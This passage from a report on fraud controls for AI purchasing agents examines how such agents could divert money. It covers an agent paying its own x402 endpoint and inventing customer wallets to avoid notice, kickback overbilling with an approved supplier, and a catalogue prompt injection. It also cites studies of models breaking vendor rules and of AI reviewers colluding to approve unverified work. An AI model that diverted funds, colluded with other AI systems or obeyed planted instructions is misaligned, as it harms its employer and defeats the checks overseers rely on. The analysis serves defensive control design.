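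MPP servers are supposed to return a receipt. The receipt's basic fields give the payment's status, method, time and reference number, but not what the seller delivered. The seller issues the receipt, so it isn't independent evidence of anything.

### What a card merchant has that an endpoint lacks

| | Card merchant | x402 endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | The acquirer or payment facilitator identifies a person | None in the protocol |
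| Category code | The acquirer or payment facilitator assigns one | None; the seller writes its own description |
| Payout | On the processor's schedule, after settlement | Within seconds, straight to the seller's wallet |
| Reversal | Chargeback | None, though a seller can send a refund |
| Record | Name, category, city and amount, on the payer's statement | Both addresses, amount and time, open to anyone |

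Category locks don't work at payment endpoints that need no merchant account, because there is no merchant category to match. Payout holds don't work either, because there is no stage at which to hold the money. The payer also can't force the money back. Visa says there is no settled way to reverse a bad payment once agents are paying other agents thousands of times an hour.

Losing chargebacks matters less for self-dealing than for ordinary bad purchases, which the payer is more likely to dispute. The missing identity check matters more, because that check was the main obstacle for an agent with no human partner.

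A payer can have an agent's x402 payments reviewed before they are signed by keeping the wallet's key in separate software that the agent has to ask for a signature. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain investigation firm TRM Labs, argues that confirmation steps, holds and review queues "have nowhere to sit" in an x402 payment, but this is true only between the signature and the settlement.

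### How much of the traffic is parties paying themselves

Researchers can count these payments from outside, unlike card payments, but a ledger shows only the transfer, not the web request behind it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that an x402 payment looks the same as any other USDC transfer authorised the same way. Most counts therefore begin with a list of known facilitators.

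The most thorough measurement is *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* by Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026). They collected every payment that 30 known x402 facilitators relayed on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started, between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. The 136.7 million payments totalled $44.1 million. The researchers then traced which wallets had funded the payers and where the sellers sent their takings.

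| What the ledger shows about payer and payee | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Same wallet, or a closed circle that no money leaves | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Linked wallets, usually with the same source of funds | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| No link found | 15.0% | 29.1% |

In November 2025, three wallets made 27.1 million payments to themselves, almost all the direct self-payment in the data. All three stopped within two seconds of each other. In another cluster, one funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which returned 98% of the money to the funder.

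Linked wallets don't always indicate fake payments, because a company that holds wallets for many customers' agents may fund them all from one account. Ling and colleagues therefore call only the closed circles manufactured, which leaves at most $20.3 million that could be genuine. Services in Coinbase's public catalogue provably received $187,861 from payers with no visible link to them. The genuine total could be anywhere between these two figures, and the range can't be narrowed from the ledger.

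The motive seems to have been publicity. Public rankings list services by number of payments, traders use the same numbers to value some crypto tokens, and facilitators were paying the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing the entire payment count would cost about $356,000 in fees. The daily count began its longest fall when the largest facilitator started charging sellers on 1 January 2026, though some of the wallet fleets were winding down that month anyway.

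Other analysts have used simpler filters and reached broadly similar results.

| Source | What it counted | What it removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge | $52.7 million on three blockchains since May 2025 | Self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, sellers with fewer than ten buyers | $25.6 million left |
| Visa, with the data firm Artemis | Payments from May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | Payments that Artemis identified as wash trading or tests | $15.0 million left |

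Four Pillars reports an earlier Artemis estimate that classed 64% of payments as "gamed" on an average day between November 2025 and February 2026, and 90% on the worst day. Artemis keeps its detection rules secret to prevent evasion, which is sensible but means outsiders can't check the figure. Vaughn, writing for Forkast, gives Artemis's estimate as about half. The share depends on the period because a few campaigns make up so much of the total.

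Two independent counts agree well by value. Copper's market newsletter, *Opening bell Issue #65*, attributes 44% of about $52 million, or roughly $23 million, to one month of Base wallets paying themselves. Ling and colleagues classify $23.9 million as fictitious. In a much smaller sample of 432,913 payments through one x402 contract, *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) also found that most of the $130,171 moved came from a single day of circular transfers.

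Very little of what remains seems to come from AI agents. Hodge first counted payers as possible agents if they made varied, small payments, which gave 7.5% of the $25.6 million, or about $1.9 million. A stricter test, which also required months of activity and either a public registration or more than one seller, gave 0.6%, or about $154,000. Hodge says the tests may miss agents that pay one service repeatedly. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its totals give an average of about 14 cents, so it may have meant the typical payment.

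### Self-payment and diversion

Almost none of this traffic would count as self-dealing in the sense that matters to an employer. The owners of those wallets moved their own money, or a promoter's, which inflated the statistics, but no payer lost anything. So neither the 21% nor the 64% can be used to estimate how often agents divert funds.

These self-payments support the second premise of the five-premise argument, that a spender can obtain or control a payee. People set up thousands of payees at almost no cost, and nothing in the payment system stopped them from paying themselves 27 million times.

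The detection methods wouldn't work well for diversion. Ling and colleagues look for money that returns to where it started, as it does in inflated traffic, but diverted money doesn't come back to the payer. If an agent paid $300 a month from its employer's wallet to its own endpoint, the payments would probably fall into the 15% with no link found, among the likeliest to be genuine. Hodge's screen would exclude them because the endpoint would have fewer than ten buyers, but it would also exclude most honest new sellers. An endpoint paid by a thousand agents with separate wallets would pass that screen.

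### Controls on wallets and payees

x402 leaves the payer's budget to others. The specification lists "client-side budget management" as out of scope, so any limit has to come from the wallet. Fireblocks' *x402 getting started*, from a company that provides wallets to businesses, points customers to tools that bound what agents spend. A limit in a wallet has the same strengths and weaknesses as a card limit, but an agent that holds the wallet's secret key can skip any budget that sits in its own software.

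A list of permitted wallet addresses is stricter than most card locks, because a merchant can make up a name but a wallet address must match the list exactly. The owner of a permitted address can transfer it only by handing over the key. Limits by web address are weaker. For example, tx402, a small open-source Python tool on PyPI, applies a shared cap to each seller's host name and includes a switch that freezes all spending. An agent with its own endpoints could get a fresh cap by registering another domain, unless an overall cap also applied.

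Two IETF proposals, neither adopted as a standard, would link a payment to the payer's permission. A May draft (IETF, 2026), set to expire on 26 November 2026, would tie each x402 payment to constraints that the payer had approved in advance. A September draft (IETF, 2026) describes a signed proof of how much an agent may spend, which x402, L402 or card systems could each check.

Some facilitators screen payments. Coinbase's facilitator, which has processed more than 100 million payments, declines those involving sanctioned or high-risk addresses. This helps against known criminals, but a wallet that an agent has just created would have no history to flag. The seller also chooses the facilitator, and the specification allows a seller to run its own, so an agent with a dishonest endpoint could avoid the ones that screen.

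The last control is the stablecoin issuer's power to freeze coins. Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze the coins at a given address, and generally does so for sanctions or on a legal order. USDC made up 99.6% of the x402 value that Hodge measured, so this control covers nearly all of it. It is close to useless to a payer who has lost $300, because the payer would need to notice the loss and persuade a court or the police to act before the holder spent the coins or swapped them for something else. L402 payments lack this control because they use Bitcoin, which has no issuer.

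### Are these systems easier to police than cards?

There is a good argument that wallet addresses are easier for a payer to check than Square accounts. On a public ledger, the payer can look up any address it has paid and see every other payment the address has received, when it was first active and where its money went next. An employer can't do that with a Square account its cardholder has paid. The Virginia secretary kept renaming her Square account, but nobody can rename a wallet address, so a ledger would have shown her payments going either to one address or to a series of new ones.

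Purchases are also easier to record, because an endpoint delivers the goods over the same connection that takes the payment. A payer can route its agents' traffic through a gateway and keep a copy of everything they bought. A wallet can enforce rules automatically. In a Mastercard (2026) press release about payments between machines, Markus Infanger of the crypto company RippleX says such rules mean that agents "can only ever do what they are authorized to do".

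Suppose a research agent can spend up to $1,000 a month from its employer's wallet and may buy data from any x402 endpoint. It sets up its own endpoint on a server it already uses for work, charges $1 a request for "market data", and calls the endpoint 300 times a month.

Every check in the protocol passes, because the signature is valid, the balance is sufficient and the amount matches the price that the agent set. The agent was authorised to buy data and has done so. Coinbase charges sellers nothing for their first 1,000 payments each month. The first payment would also help the endpoint look legitimate, because Coinbase's catalogue lists any endpoint that supplies the right description once the facilitator has settled a payment for it.

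The ledger would then show a new address whose only customer is the employer. Anyone who looked would find that suspicious, which is an advantage over cards. But honest endpoints look much the same. Ling and colleagues matched the Base listings in Coinbase's catalogue to 811 recipient addresses. Only 624 had ever received a payment, and half of those had taken less than $4 in total. A payer that investigated every seller with hardly any customers would mostly investigate harmless ones.

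The agent could also invent customers. It could create twenty wallets, put a few dollars of its revenue in each and have them make 500 small purchases a month, still within the free allowance. Tracing the wallets' funding back to the endpoint would expose this, but few companies would commission an analyst to do that when only $300 a month is at stake.

Once the agent has the money, it can spend it without a bank account. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, an article from an investor in the field, describes web-scraping searches on sale over x402 for a cent each. The agent could buy those, or model output, using the wallet that received the diverted funds. The payer would be able to see each purchase on the ledger but couldn't stop any of them.

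A list of permitted addresses blocks this scheme at the first call, provided that someone other than the agent writes the list. So public rails may well be easier to police if the payer decides in advance whom its agents can pay. If the payer lets agents buy from any endpoint, payments on these rails are easier to investigate afterwards but probably harder to police at the time, because there is no identity check, payout hold or chargeback to fall back on when the payer misses a warning.

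### Whether a per-agent card reaches an endpoint

A card can't pay an x402 endpoint directly, because the endpoint requires a transfer to a wallet address and card networks pay merchants through their acquirers. A payer whose agents have only cards is therefore protected from the scheme above, unless something connects the two systems. Several companies are building such connections, and some check sellers more thoroughly than others.

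With MPP's card method, the buyer's side gets a single-use card token, encrypted so that only the seller can read it, and the seller's server charges it through a payment gateway, according to the Machine Payments Protocol documentation. The seller therefore needs an arrangement with a card processor, which brings back the identity check and the possibility of a chargeback. Visa wrote the card specification. The company also has a command-line tool that lets agents pay for data feeds and other online services by card, according to The Defiant's *Visa Bets on Agentic Commerce With CLI Payment Tool for AI Agents*.

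Nevermined, which handles payments for agents, similarly accepts cards only for sellers who have connected their own Stripe account. Its *x402 card delegation* extends x402 so that an agent can pay an x402 server from a card, up to a set amount and for a set time. The seller picks the payment processor. An agent that wanted to sell to itself this way would again need to find a human to pass Stripe's checks.

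Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines* deserves the closest attention because it could move money from a card to a wallet address. A business sets a spending limit and funds it by card, stablecoin wallet or credit. Its agent then pays sellers with digital vouchers, and the sellers can collect in ordinary money or stablecoins. Mastercard says the service connects "verified participants", but its announcement describes the credentials that agents carry, not what a seller has to prove. The service adds little risk if its check on sellers is as strict as the one for a merchant account, but if a wallet address is enough, an agent could use a per-agent card to pay its own endpoint.

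The agent could also take a cruder route, using its card to buy stablecoins from an exchange and sending them to any wallet. Card networks give cryptocurrency sellers their own category code, so a card restricted to software and cloud merchants would decline the purchase. A card with only an amount limit might allow it, leaving the exchange's customer check as the only identity check. That customer would normally be the employer or one of its staff, whose details the agent may already have.

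## Approved-vendor lists and overbilling by approved sellers

An approved-vendor list, or allowlist, names the only payees a spender may pay. On a card it is a merchant lock that the payer sets in advance, and on a wallet it is a set of permitted addresses. The issuer or wallet software blocks payments to anyone else, regardless of the price or the agent's reasons.

An approved-vendor list is the most direct answer to the argument's second premise, that a spender can obtain or control a payee that the card will pay. The agent may still find a person willing to open a merchant account, or generate a wallet address for free, but the first charge fails, so the shell vendor Harbor Cloud Tools never gets its first $499. The list blocks the payment before any money moves, doesn't depend on anyone noticing the fraud, and works even if an outsider takes over the agent. A company whose agents buy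 from the same dozen suppliers every month could adopt one right away and lose very little.

An approved-vendor list is more of a hindrance to an agent whose job is to find new sellers. It also matters where the list is kept. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested what happens when a vendor rule appears only in the agent's instructions. They set up twelve AI models as a company's purchasing assistant and asked each to choose one of five vendors for a toner order. An environmental rule in the instructions favoured two vendors, which charged $5,200 and $5,800. The other three charged between $2,800 and $3,100.

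Compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. When the instructions stated only that the regulation required certified vendors, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the instructions also mentioned a small and unlikely fine, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%, apparently because the savings seemed to outweigh the risk of the fine. The models broke the rule to save the company money, which isn't self-dealing, and they were fairly open about it. Their stated reasoning mentioned the rule in 96% of more than 6,000 violations. But because a model may drop a vendor rule to save its employer $2,400, the card issuer has to enforce the approved-vendor list.

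### How a bad payee gets onto a good list

In most companies, the person who needs a supplier proposes it. An approved-vendor list would not have stopped either scheme, because the advertising writer's girlfriend added his business as a vendor herself and the Colorado chief executive had the authority to approve OPTO.

An AI agent could influence the choice of vendor nearly as much without formal authority as with it. Suppose a manager asks the agent to research backup software and recommend a vendor, and it recommends Harbor Cloud Tools with a neat comparison table. The manager approves that one name and reasonably feels that a human made the decision.

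A list also fails if people can buy from sellers who aren't on it. The New Zealand employee bought through his wife's intermediaries even though his company had an approved supplier. Presumably nothing checked the supplier's name when the payment went out.

Approving a platform can mean approving everyone who sells through it. A general entry for PayPal on a payer's list would cover all three of the Geological Survey employee's invented vendors. The same problem arises when an online marketplace charges the card in its own name and then pays independent sellers. The payer has vetted the marketplace, and the marketplace may have checked its sellers, but nobody has checked whether any of those sellers is connected to the payer's own agent. An agent with a human partner could list a product there and buy it with the company card.

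The payer can narrow this gap by approving the merchant behind the processor, where the payment data identify that merchant, and by having a person review marketplace purchases. A card can't restrict an agent to goods that the marketplace itself sells.

### A 15% surcharge from a real supplier

Suppose a company has approved Northline Supply, a genuine wholesaler, after a proper check. Each month the company's AI agent buys goods there that would cost $10,000 at market prices. Northline agrees with the agent, or with somebody directing it, to add 15% and split the excess equally. Each invoice comes to $11,500, and each side gets $750. If the arrangement lasts 14 months, the median duration of billing schemes, the company overpays by $21,000.

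| Record | What it contains | Does it look normal? |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor list | Northline, approved after a real check | Yes |
| Purchase order | The right goods for $11,500 | Yes, because the agent wrote it |
| Warehouse receipt | Every item, in the right quantity | Yes, and it is true |
| Invoice | The same goods for $11,500 | Yes, it matches the order |
| Card statement | Northline, correct category, under a $12,000 limit | Yes |
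| Other sellers' prices | About $10,000 for the same goods | No, if somebody looks |
| Northline's payment to the agent | $750 a month | No, but the company never sees it |

A tighter limit would make the overbilling a little easier to notice. With a cap of exactly $10,000, the company would get only $8,696 worth of goods at the inflated prices and would start to run short, and people tend to notice shortages sooner than high prices.

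Northline could instead bill for goods it never sends and gain the whole price rather than 15% of it. The warehouse would then have no record of receiving them, so a careful pair would stick to padding prices or bill for services.

An approved cloud provider could make the side payment in free computing instead of cash. Giving the agent $750 worth of computing would cost the provider less than $750, and no payment would appear in anyone's accounts.

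### Why side payments weaken supervision

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper published in a journal the following year, analysed such deals using a model with three parties. The principal owns the organisation, the agent does the work, and the supervisor watches the agent on the principal's behalf. ("Agent" is the economists' term and does not refer to AI.) Wu (2010), in *A note on hierarchies and bureaucracies*, restates the model and notes that the principal can also be a buyer of what the agent makes. That version fits the Northline case. The company is the principal, Northline is the agent, and the company's AI buyer is the supervisor, since its job is to notice when a price is too high.

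In a purchasing version of the model, the seller knows whether its costs are low or high, and the principal doesn't. A seller with low costs wants to pass for one with high costs and keep the difference. The supervisor sometimes gets proof of the true costs, which it can hide but can't forge. The seller will therefore pay the supervisor to hide it, and the supervisor stays honest only if

reward for reporting ≥ share of the side payment that arrives × seller's gain from silence

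Northline gains $1,500 a month if the supervisor stays silent, so it could offer a bribe of up to that much. Bribes usually lose some value because the parties have to disguise them and run a risk. If the supervisor would receive 80% of the value, the company has to offer at least $1,200 for exposing the surcharge, and it keeps only $300 of the $1,500 it saves. The possibility of a bribe therefore makes supervision expensive even when nobody pays one. A principal that finds this too expensive will supervise less or tolerate some overcharging. This is Tirole's central point, that coalitions can greatly reduce supervisory effort and communication inside an organisation.

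Under the same inequality, making side payments harder to receive may be a cheaper remedy. If only half of a payment arrived, the necessary reward would drop to $750. An AI agent with no wallet, account or login of its own would be hard to bribe with cash, though it might still be able to use free computing.

Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish a supervisor who checks and then misreports the result from one who takes money to stop checking. An AI agent that stops looking for lower prices is much easier to overlook than one that finds a lower price and suppresses it, because the second has probably left a record of the search in its logs.

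A second supervisor raises the seller's costs, but the seller may be able to bribe both. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026), a theoretical paper, suggests that when checkers can talk but can't pay each other, the principal can penalise evaluations that match the evaluated party's own information too closely. When checkers can pay each other, those at the top need incentives stronger than the largest bribe anyone below could offer.

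Rewards and bribes work only on a supervisor that wants something. If the AI buyer has no aims of its own, offering it $750 achieves nothing, but a dishonest seller can manipulate it without paying a bribe. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an invented example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. A vendor plants text in its catalogue telling the reader to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows the instruction and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. If every order was at the limit, the overpayment comes to about 333,000 rupees, and the vendor keeps all of it.

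### How much overpayment is corruption

An overpriced invoice looks the same whether the buyer took a kickback or just didn't compare prices. *Active and passive waste in government spending* (Bandiera, Prat and Valletti, 2009) presents a way to separate the two in Italian public purchasing. It distinguishes active waste, which benefits the official who makes the decision, as a bribe does, from passive waste, which comes from incompetence or red tape and doesn't benefit the official.

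The data cover 6,068 purchases of 21 kinds of ordinary goods, such as paper, desks and laptops, by 208 public bodies between 1999 and 2005. In 2000 Italy set up a central agency, Consip, which negotiated prices that other public bodies could use. An official who takes kickbacks from the usual supplier would lose them by switching to Consip and so should avoid it, while one who overpays through carelessness loses nothing by switching and saves some work. If the bodies that paid the most were also the most likely to use Consip, carelessness is the better explanation for the high prices.

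The researchers attributed 83% of the estimated waste to carelessness. The working-paper version, by Prat, Bandiera and Valletti (2008), reports that central government paid at least 22% more than semi-autonomous agencies for equivalent goods. FREE Policy Briefs, a series on economic policy, cites their estimate that public buyers would save 21% of their spending if they all paid what buyers at the 10th percentile paid. If active waste made up the remaining 17% of that figure, it was about 3.6% of spending. That is far below Northline's 15%, but it is an average over honest and dishonest officials.

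The method could miss some corruption for two reasons. First, the survey covered standard goods, whose prices are easy to compare, and an official looking for a kickback would do better with custom services. Second, the officials who signed the contracts also filled in the questionnaires. They did have reason to be truthful, because the Treasury asked for random samples of contracts and an official could lose their job for lying, according to the notes that Lotti, Muço and colleagues (2024) published with a later study's data.

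In August 1996, as part of a crackdown, the Buenos Aires health department began collecting the prices that the city's 33 public hospitals paid for simple supplies. In October it started sending the comparisons back to their purchasing offices. Savedoff (2008) reports in *The impact of information and accountability on hospital procurement corruption* that the most expensive ethyl alcohol cost ten times as much as the cheapest, and that differences in volume, credit and distance didn't explain the price gaps.

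Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, found that prices fell by 15% in the first nine months, then rose again but stayed 10% below their starting level. Savedoff points out that prices began to fall in September, before anybody had received a report, so the buyers can't have been learning from the comparisons. Fear of exposure explains the fall better. Lazy but honest buyers might also have tried harder once their bosses were watching, so kickbacks may not account for the whole 15%. Savedoff thinks prices rose again because nothing happened to the people who had overpaid.

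Di Tella and Schargrodsky also found that in the later phase, when a buyer still stood some chance of getting caught, hospitals that paid their buyers 10% more paid at least 2% less for supplies. A well-paid buyer has more to lose by getting caught. Higher pay can't deter an AI agent, which has no salary, though the company that supplies the agent could lose customers.

### Remedies and where they stop

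The standard check on invoices is a three-way match, in which someone compares the purchase order, the record of what arrived and the invoice before paying. This catches duplicate invoices, short deliveries and prices that rose after the order. With cards the match often comes after payment, but software can do it easily if the card carries an order number. The match doesn't catch Northline, because the inflated price of $11,500 was in the order from the start and so appears in all three documents. It helps more if the price comes from a contract that somebody else negotiated.

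Price benchmarks address overcharging directly. *Indirect Savings from Public Procurement Centralization* (Lotti, Muço and colleagues, 2023) examines only the purchases in the Italian data that were made outside Consip. After Consip entered a market, those buyers paid 22% less on average, whether or not a Consip contract was open, which suggests they used its published prices as a guide. The savings came mostly from complicated goods such as laptops and projectors, and went mostly to the less competent buyers.

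Smaller gains are also common. *Transparency and Negotiated Prices* (Grennan and Swanson, 2018) found that US hospitals with access to their peers' prices saved 3.9% on the items where they had the most to gain, expensive products that doctors choose and hospitals buy in bulk. Existing contracts limited the savings.

A benchmark can't prove collusion either. *Drivers of Public Procurement Prices* (Allende, Atal and colleagues, 2023) found a 16% gap between Chilean public agencies at the 10th and 90th percentiles of what they paid for the same medicines, and a 15% surcharge would fit inside that gap. Differences in the number of competing sellers explained three times as much of the price variation as differences between buyers did. Northline would be easier to catch by comparing its prices with its own earlier ones, since a jump from $10,000 to $11,500 for identical goods stands out. There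 would be no such jump if it had charged the higher price from the first order or raised it by 1% a month.

Somebody also has to choose the benchmark. Purchasing officers in Brazil often have some discretion over the reference price for an auction, according to *More Information Lower Price*. If the company's AI buyer supplies the "market price" on its own purchase request, the benchmark is useless as a check. A company with many agents can get a better benchmark by comparing what they all pay for the same product.

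Software can collect competing quotes much faster than people can, and at almost no cost, so a payer could reasonably ask for them on small purchases too. The quotes are still easy to rig, as in the Homeland Security case. An agent that picks which sellers to ask can pick two expensive ones, so separate software should choose the sellers.

Finally, the person who adds vendors shouldn't be the one who pays them. This separation protects well against a single dishonest spender. It would have blocked the advertising writer if a stranger had controlled the vendor file, and it forces an AI agent with a shell vendor to get a second party's cooperation. It does much less to prevent overbilling by Northline, which belongs on the list. Preventing that requires extending the separation to whoever sets the price.

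### Can one AI agent check another?

Experiments on mutual checking suggest some caution about giving the second role to another AI agent. Shi and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI agents verify each other's work under a rule that each approval must rest on the partner's complete log. The logs were too long to send through the channel between them, so the only correct answer was to reject. *PROVE* (2026), which proposes a training method against the problem, reports that the agents came to approve without the required evidence in 93.6% of runs across ten models. The agents' reward depended on whether the work was correct, which it was 87% of the time, so approving usually earned the reward.

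Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, then tried to stop this behavior in three newer models. Even after being told that the rewards had stopped, the pairs approved each other's unverified work in 56% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 97% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When Cahyono replaced one member of a pair, the remaining member still approved unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. The new member always refused to approve unverified work when there was no reward, but often began approving it if the rewards continued.

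No money changed hands in these tests, and the work was mostly fine, so this is closer to two clerks who have stopped reading the paperwork than to a kickback. A dishonest seller could still exploit it. A purchasing reviewer could easily fail in the same way if it sees only a summary of each order and gets complaints only when it delays one.

Two of Cahyono's changes worked. Wiping both agents' memories ended the behaviour in every case. So did letting the full logs through. Agents that had been approving blindly now read the logs, and they accepted planted faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. An AI reviewer should therefore see the actual quotes and invoices, and it probably shouldn't keep a long memory of working with the buyer it checks.

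### Do AI buyers and sellers overpay or collude?

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, put AI agents on both sides of a market where buyers can't judge what they need, as with car repairs. Four sellers and four buyers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, traded for up to 16 rounds. Each buyer was equally likely to have a small problem or a big one. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both. A seller could cheat by using the wrong treatment, or by providing the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one.

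Sellers with no particular instructions, or with instructions to look after themselves, tried to cheat throughout all the rounds. Buyers judged offers by how low the prices were and ignored the incentives those prices gave the seller. For example, a seller who charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 9 for the expensive one makes a profit of 1 on the first and 3 on the second, so it will want to sell the expensive one every time. Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds made little difference. Sellers told to care about fairness or total welfare rarely cheated, but a payer doesn't write the seller's instructions.

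Buyers sometimes overpay out of haste. In one test from *MemoryArena* (2026), a benchmark for shopping and other long tasks, GPT-5-mini paid $19.99 for the first moisturiser it opened, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash kept looking and found a suitable one for $13.45. Newer models probably shop better, but GPT-5-mini overpaid by 49% with no dishonesty involved, so a high price alone is weak evidence of a kickback.

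Sellers can also collude with each other without the buyer's involvement. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises experiments in which AI pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to cooperate. Agents whose instructions stressed long-run profit set higher prices than agents whose instructions pointed out that lower prices sell more. These higher prices sometimes exceeded what a monopolist would charge. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that prices in auction markets settled at the competitive level less reliably when the buyers and sellers were AI agents than when they were people.

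These experiments didn't offer an AI buyer a share of the overcharge, so they provide little evidence of how many would take it, but they are relevant to how long a vendor list should be. Cahyono cites earlier work in which adding sellers generally reduced collusion among AI pricing agents, though not at every step. A company that approves only two sellers for a product, to keep shell vendors out, may pay more than one that approves ten, even if its agent is honest.

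## Payout holds, reserves, fees and the recovery of diverted money

The argument's third premise is that money can leave the payee's account before anyone acts. Card processors hold money back, but mainly to protect themselves against chargebacks. How much that helps the payer depends on how soon somebody complains and on what grounds.

### What processors charge and how long they hold money

Stripe and Square publish these terms for US merchants:

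| | Stripe | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Fee on an online card payment | 2.9% + 30¢ | 3.3% + 30¢ on the free plan, 2.9% + 30¢ on two paid plans |
| First payout | 7 to 14 days after the first payment | Next business day |
| Later payouts | 2 business days after each charge | Next business day |
| Instant payout | Usually within 30 minutes, but not for new merchants | 1.95% fee; new sellers get one a day, up to $2,000 |
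| Reserve, if there is one | Normally 30 to 90 days | Length varies; review after at least six months |
| Account under suspicion | Typically no payouts for 120 days | No payouts during an investigation, with no fixed limit |

The longest routine delay at either Stripe or Square is Stripe's wait for the first payout. According to Stripe's *Receive payouts*, this wait can exceed 14 days for some industries and countries, and Stripe tells new merchants that it "cannot be waived under any circumstances". Square has no equivalent wait and starts every seller on next-business-day transfers, according to its *Set up and edit transfer options*.

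Ordinary shops can afford the fees. The Stripe rate comes from Stripe's worked examples, and the Square rates come from Square's *Know what processing fees you’ll pay*.

A rolling reserve is a share of each payment that the processor holds for a set period to cover later chargebacks. In an example from Stripe's *Reserves*, Stripe takes a $3.20 fee from a $100 sale, pays out 75% of the remaining $96.80 after two working days, and holds the other 25%, or $24.20, for 30 days. PayPal's *What are reserves?* gives the example of 10% held for 90 days.

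Processors hold reserves because they are liable. Stripe says it is responsible for disputes and refunds when a business takes payments but can't fulfil the orders, so it sets each reserve according to how likely that is. Square's reasons for considering a reserve include advance payment, an industry with many disputes, erratic sales and being new to Square.

A shell vendor whose only customer is the agent has no disputes, because the agent never complains. It may get a reserve for being new, but after a few months of steady charges it would look like a very safe merchant. Reserves are also rare. Square said during the COVID-19 pandemic that fewer than 0.3% of its sellers had one, and though the share may have changed, most sellers probably still have none. Square also tells sellers before a reserve starts so they can decide whether to continue, which gives a dishonest seller time to move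 to another processor.

Holds on suspicious accounts are much stricter. When Stripe (2026) judges an account an unacceptable risk, it may stop new charges, pause payouts and refund cardholders. After 120 days it reviews the case and may release the balance, keep holding it or cancel the payout. Square (2026) may defer payouts "temporarily or indefinitely" during an investigation. It doesn't give a typical length, but in a post on its forum, *Square deactivated my account and has not released my money*, one seller complained of waiting more than 90 days over a single transaction.

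A processor may not be allowed to hold a merchant's money indefinitely. *DRN 5641123*, a decision by the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against financial firms, concerns a merchant whose payouts Stripe paused after noticing payments that customers didn't seem to have authorised. Stripe paid the merchant £7,500 on 6 November 2023 and then nothing until April 2024. The ombudsman accepted the pause but thought it should have ended 120 days after the November payout, in early March. A payer that finds a shell vendor should therefore report it to the vendor's processor quickly, while there may still be a balance to freeze.

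### How much the spender can withdraw

Suppose an agent pays its own shell vendor a steady amount each month until somebody notices. The amount withdrawn by then is

b(1 − f − r)(T − d) + br(T − R)

where

- b is the spending per month
- f is the share that goes in fees
- d is the payout delay in months
- r is the share held in reserve
- R is how many months the processor holds it
- T is the month of detection

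The first part covers ordinary payouts. The vendor receives each charge minus the fee and the reserve, but the processor has not yet paid out the charges from the last d months. The second part is the reserve money that the processor has already released, which is zero if detection comes before the first release (T is at most R).

With illustrative terms of b = $1,000, f = 3.2%, d = a quarter of a month, r = 10% and R = 6, the vendor has withdrawn $1,000 × 0.868 × 0.75 = $651 after one month, or about 65% of the spending. After 14 months, the median duration of billing schemes, it has withdrawn about 91%.

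Those terms are stricter than most merchants face. The table shows the result under current terms. The fee calculation assumes two $500 charges a month, and the other calculations assume evenly spread spending. Two business days average about three calendar days once weekends are included. Two days is a cautious figure for Square. The last row uses the 25% from Stripe's example and 90 days, the top of Stripe's normal range of 30 to 90 days.

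| Terms | Fee share | Payout delay | Reserve | Withdrawn after 1 month | Withdrawn after 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 3.2% | 7.5 days | 10% for 6 months | $651 (65%) | $12,735 (91%) |
| Square, no reserve | 3.36% | 2 days | None | $902 (90%) | $13,465 (96%) |
| Stripe, no reserve | 2.96% | 3 days | None | $873 (87%) | $13,489 (96%) |
| Stripe, with a reserve | 2.96% | 3 days | 25% for 3 months | $648 (65%) | $12,764 (91%) |

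The formula takes the reserve from the whole charge, while Stripe takes it after the fee, but this changes the results by less than one percentage point. The assumption that spending is even across the month matters more. An agent that charged its full $1,000 on the first would have moved about $970 out of Stripe by the end of the month, instead of $873.

So the third premise holds for an ordinary merchant account, and even more easily for payment endpoints, which settle within seconds and have no reserve.

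### Fees, holds and the speed of detection

Fees would do little to deter a thief. Over 14 months Stripe would take about $414 of the $14,000, and Square's free plan would take $56 more. The fixed 30¢ fee does discourage very small charges, because it brings the total fee on $1 to about a third of the amount. An agent that hid the diversion among tiny payments would do better to use an endpoint.

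Paying extra for instant payouts is also usually a waste. If the vendor took every payout instantly from Square at 1.95%, it would have about $948 after one month instead of $902. But the fee applies to every transfer, while the ordinary delay affects only the last couple of days' charges. By these figures, the vendor gains from instant transfers only if it is detected within about three and a half months.

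A payout hold helps only if someone detects the fraud before the hold ends. If somebody notices after one week, the agent has charged about $233. A new Stripe merchant would probably have received none of it, because the first payout takes at least seven days, while a Square seller would already have about $161. A month later, the first-payout delay has no effect. The delay also starts with the first payment, so the owner of a shell vendor could presumably make a $1 sale, wait two weeks and then begin charging in earnest.

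A reserve catches more but stops growing after the holding period, when the processor releases as much each month as it adds. If the processor holds 25% for three months on spending of $1,000 a month, the reserve never exceeds $750, which is small compared with $14,000. The Virginia secretary moved her Square takings to her own bank accounts for more than six years, so a 90-day reserve would have held only part of the last three months' takings.

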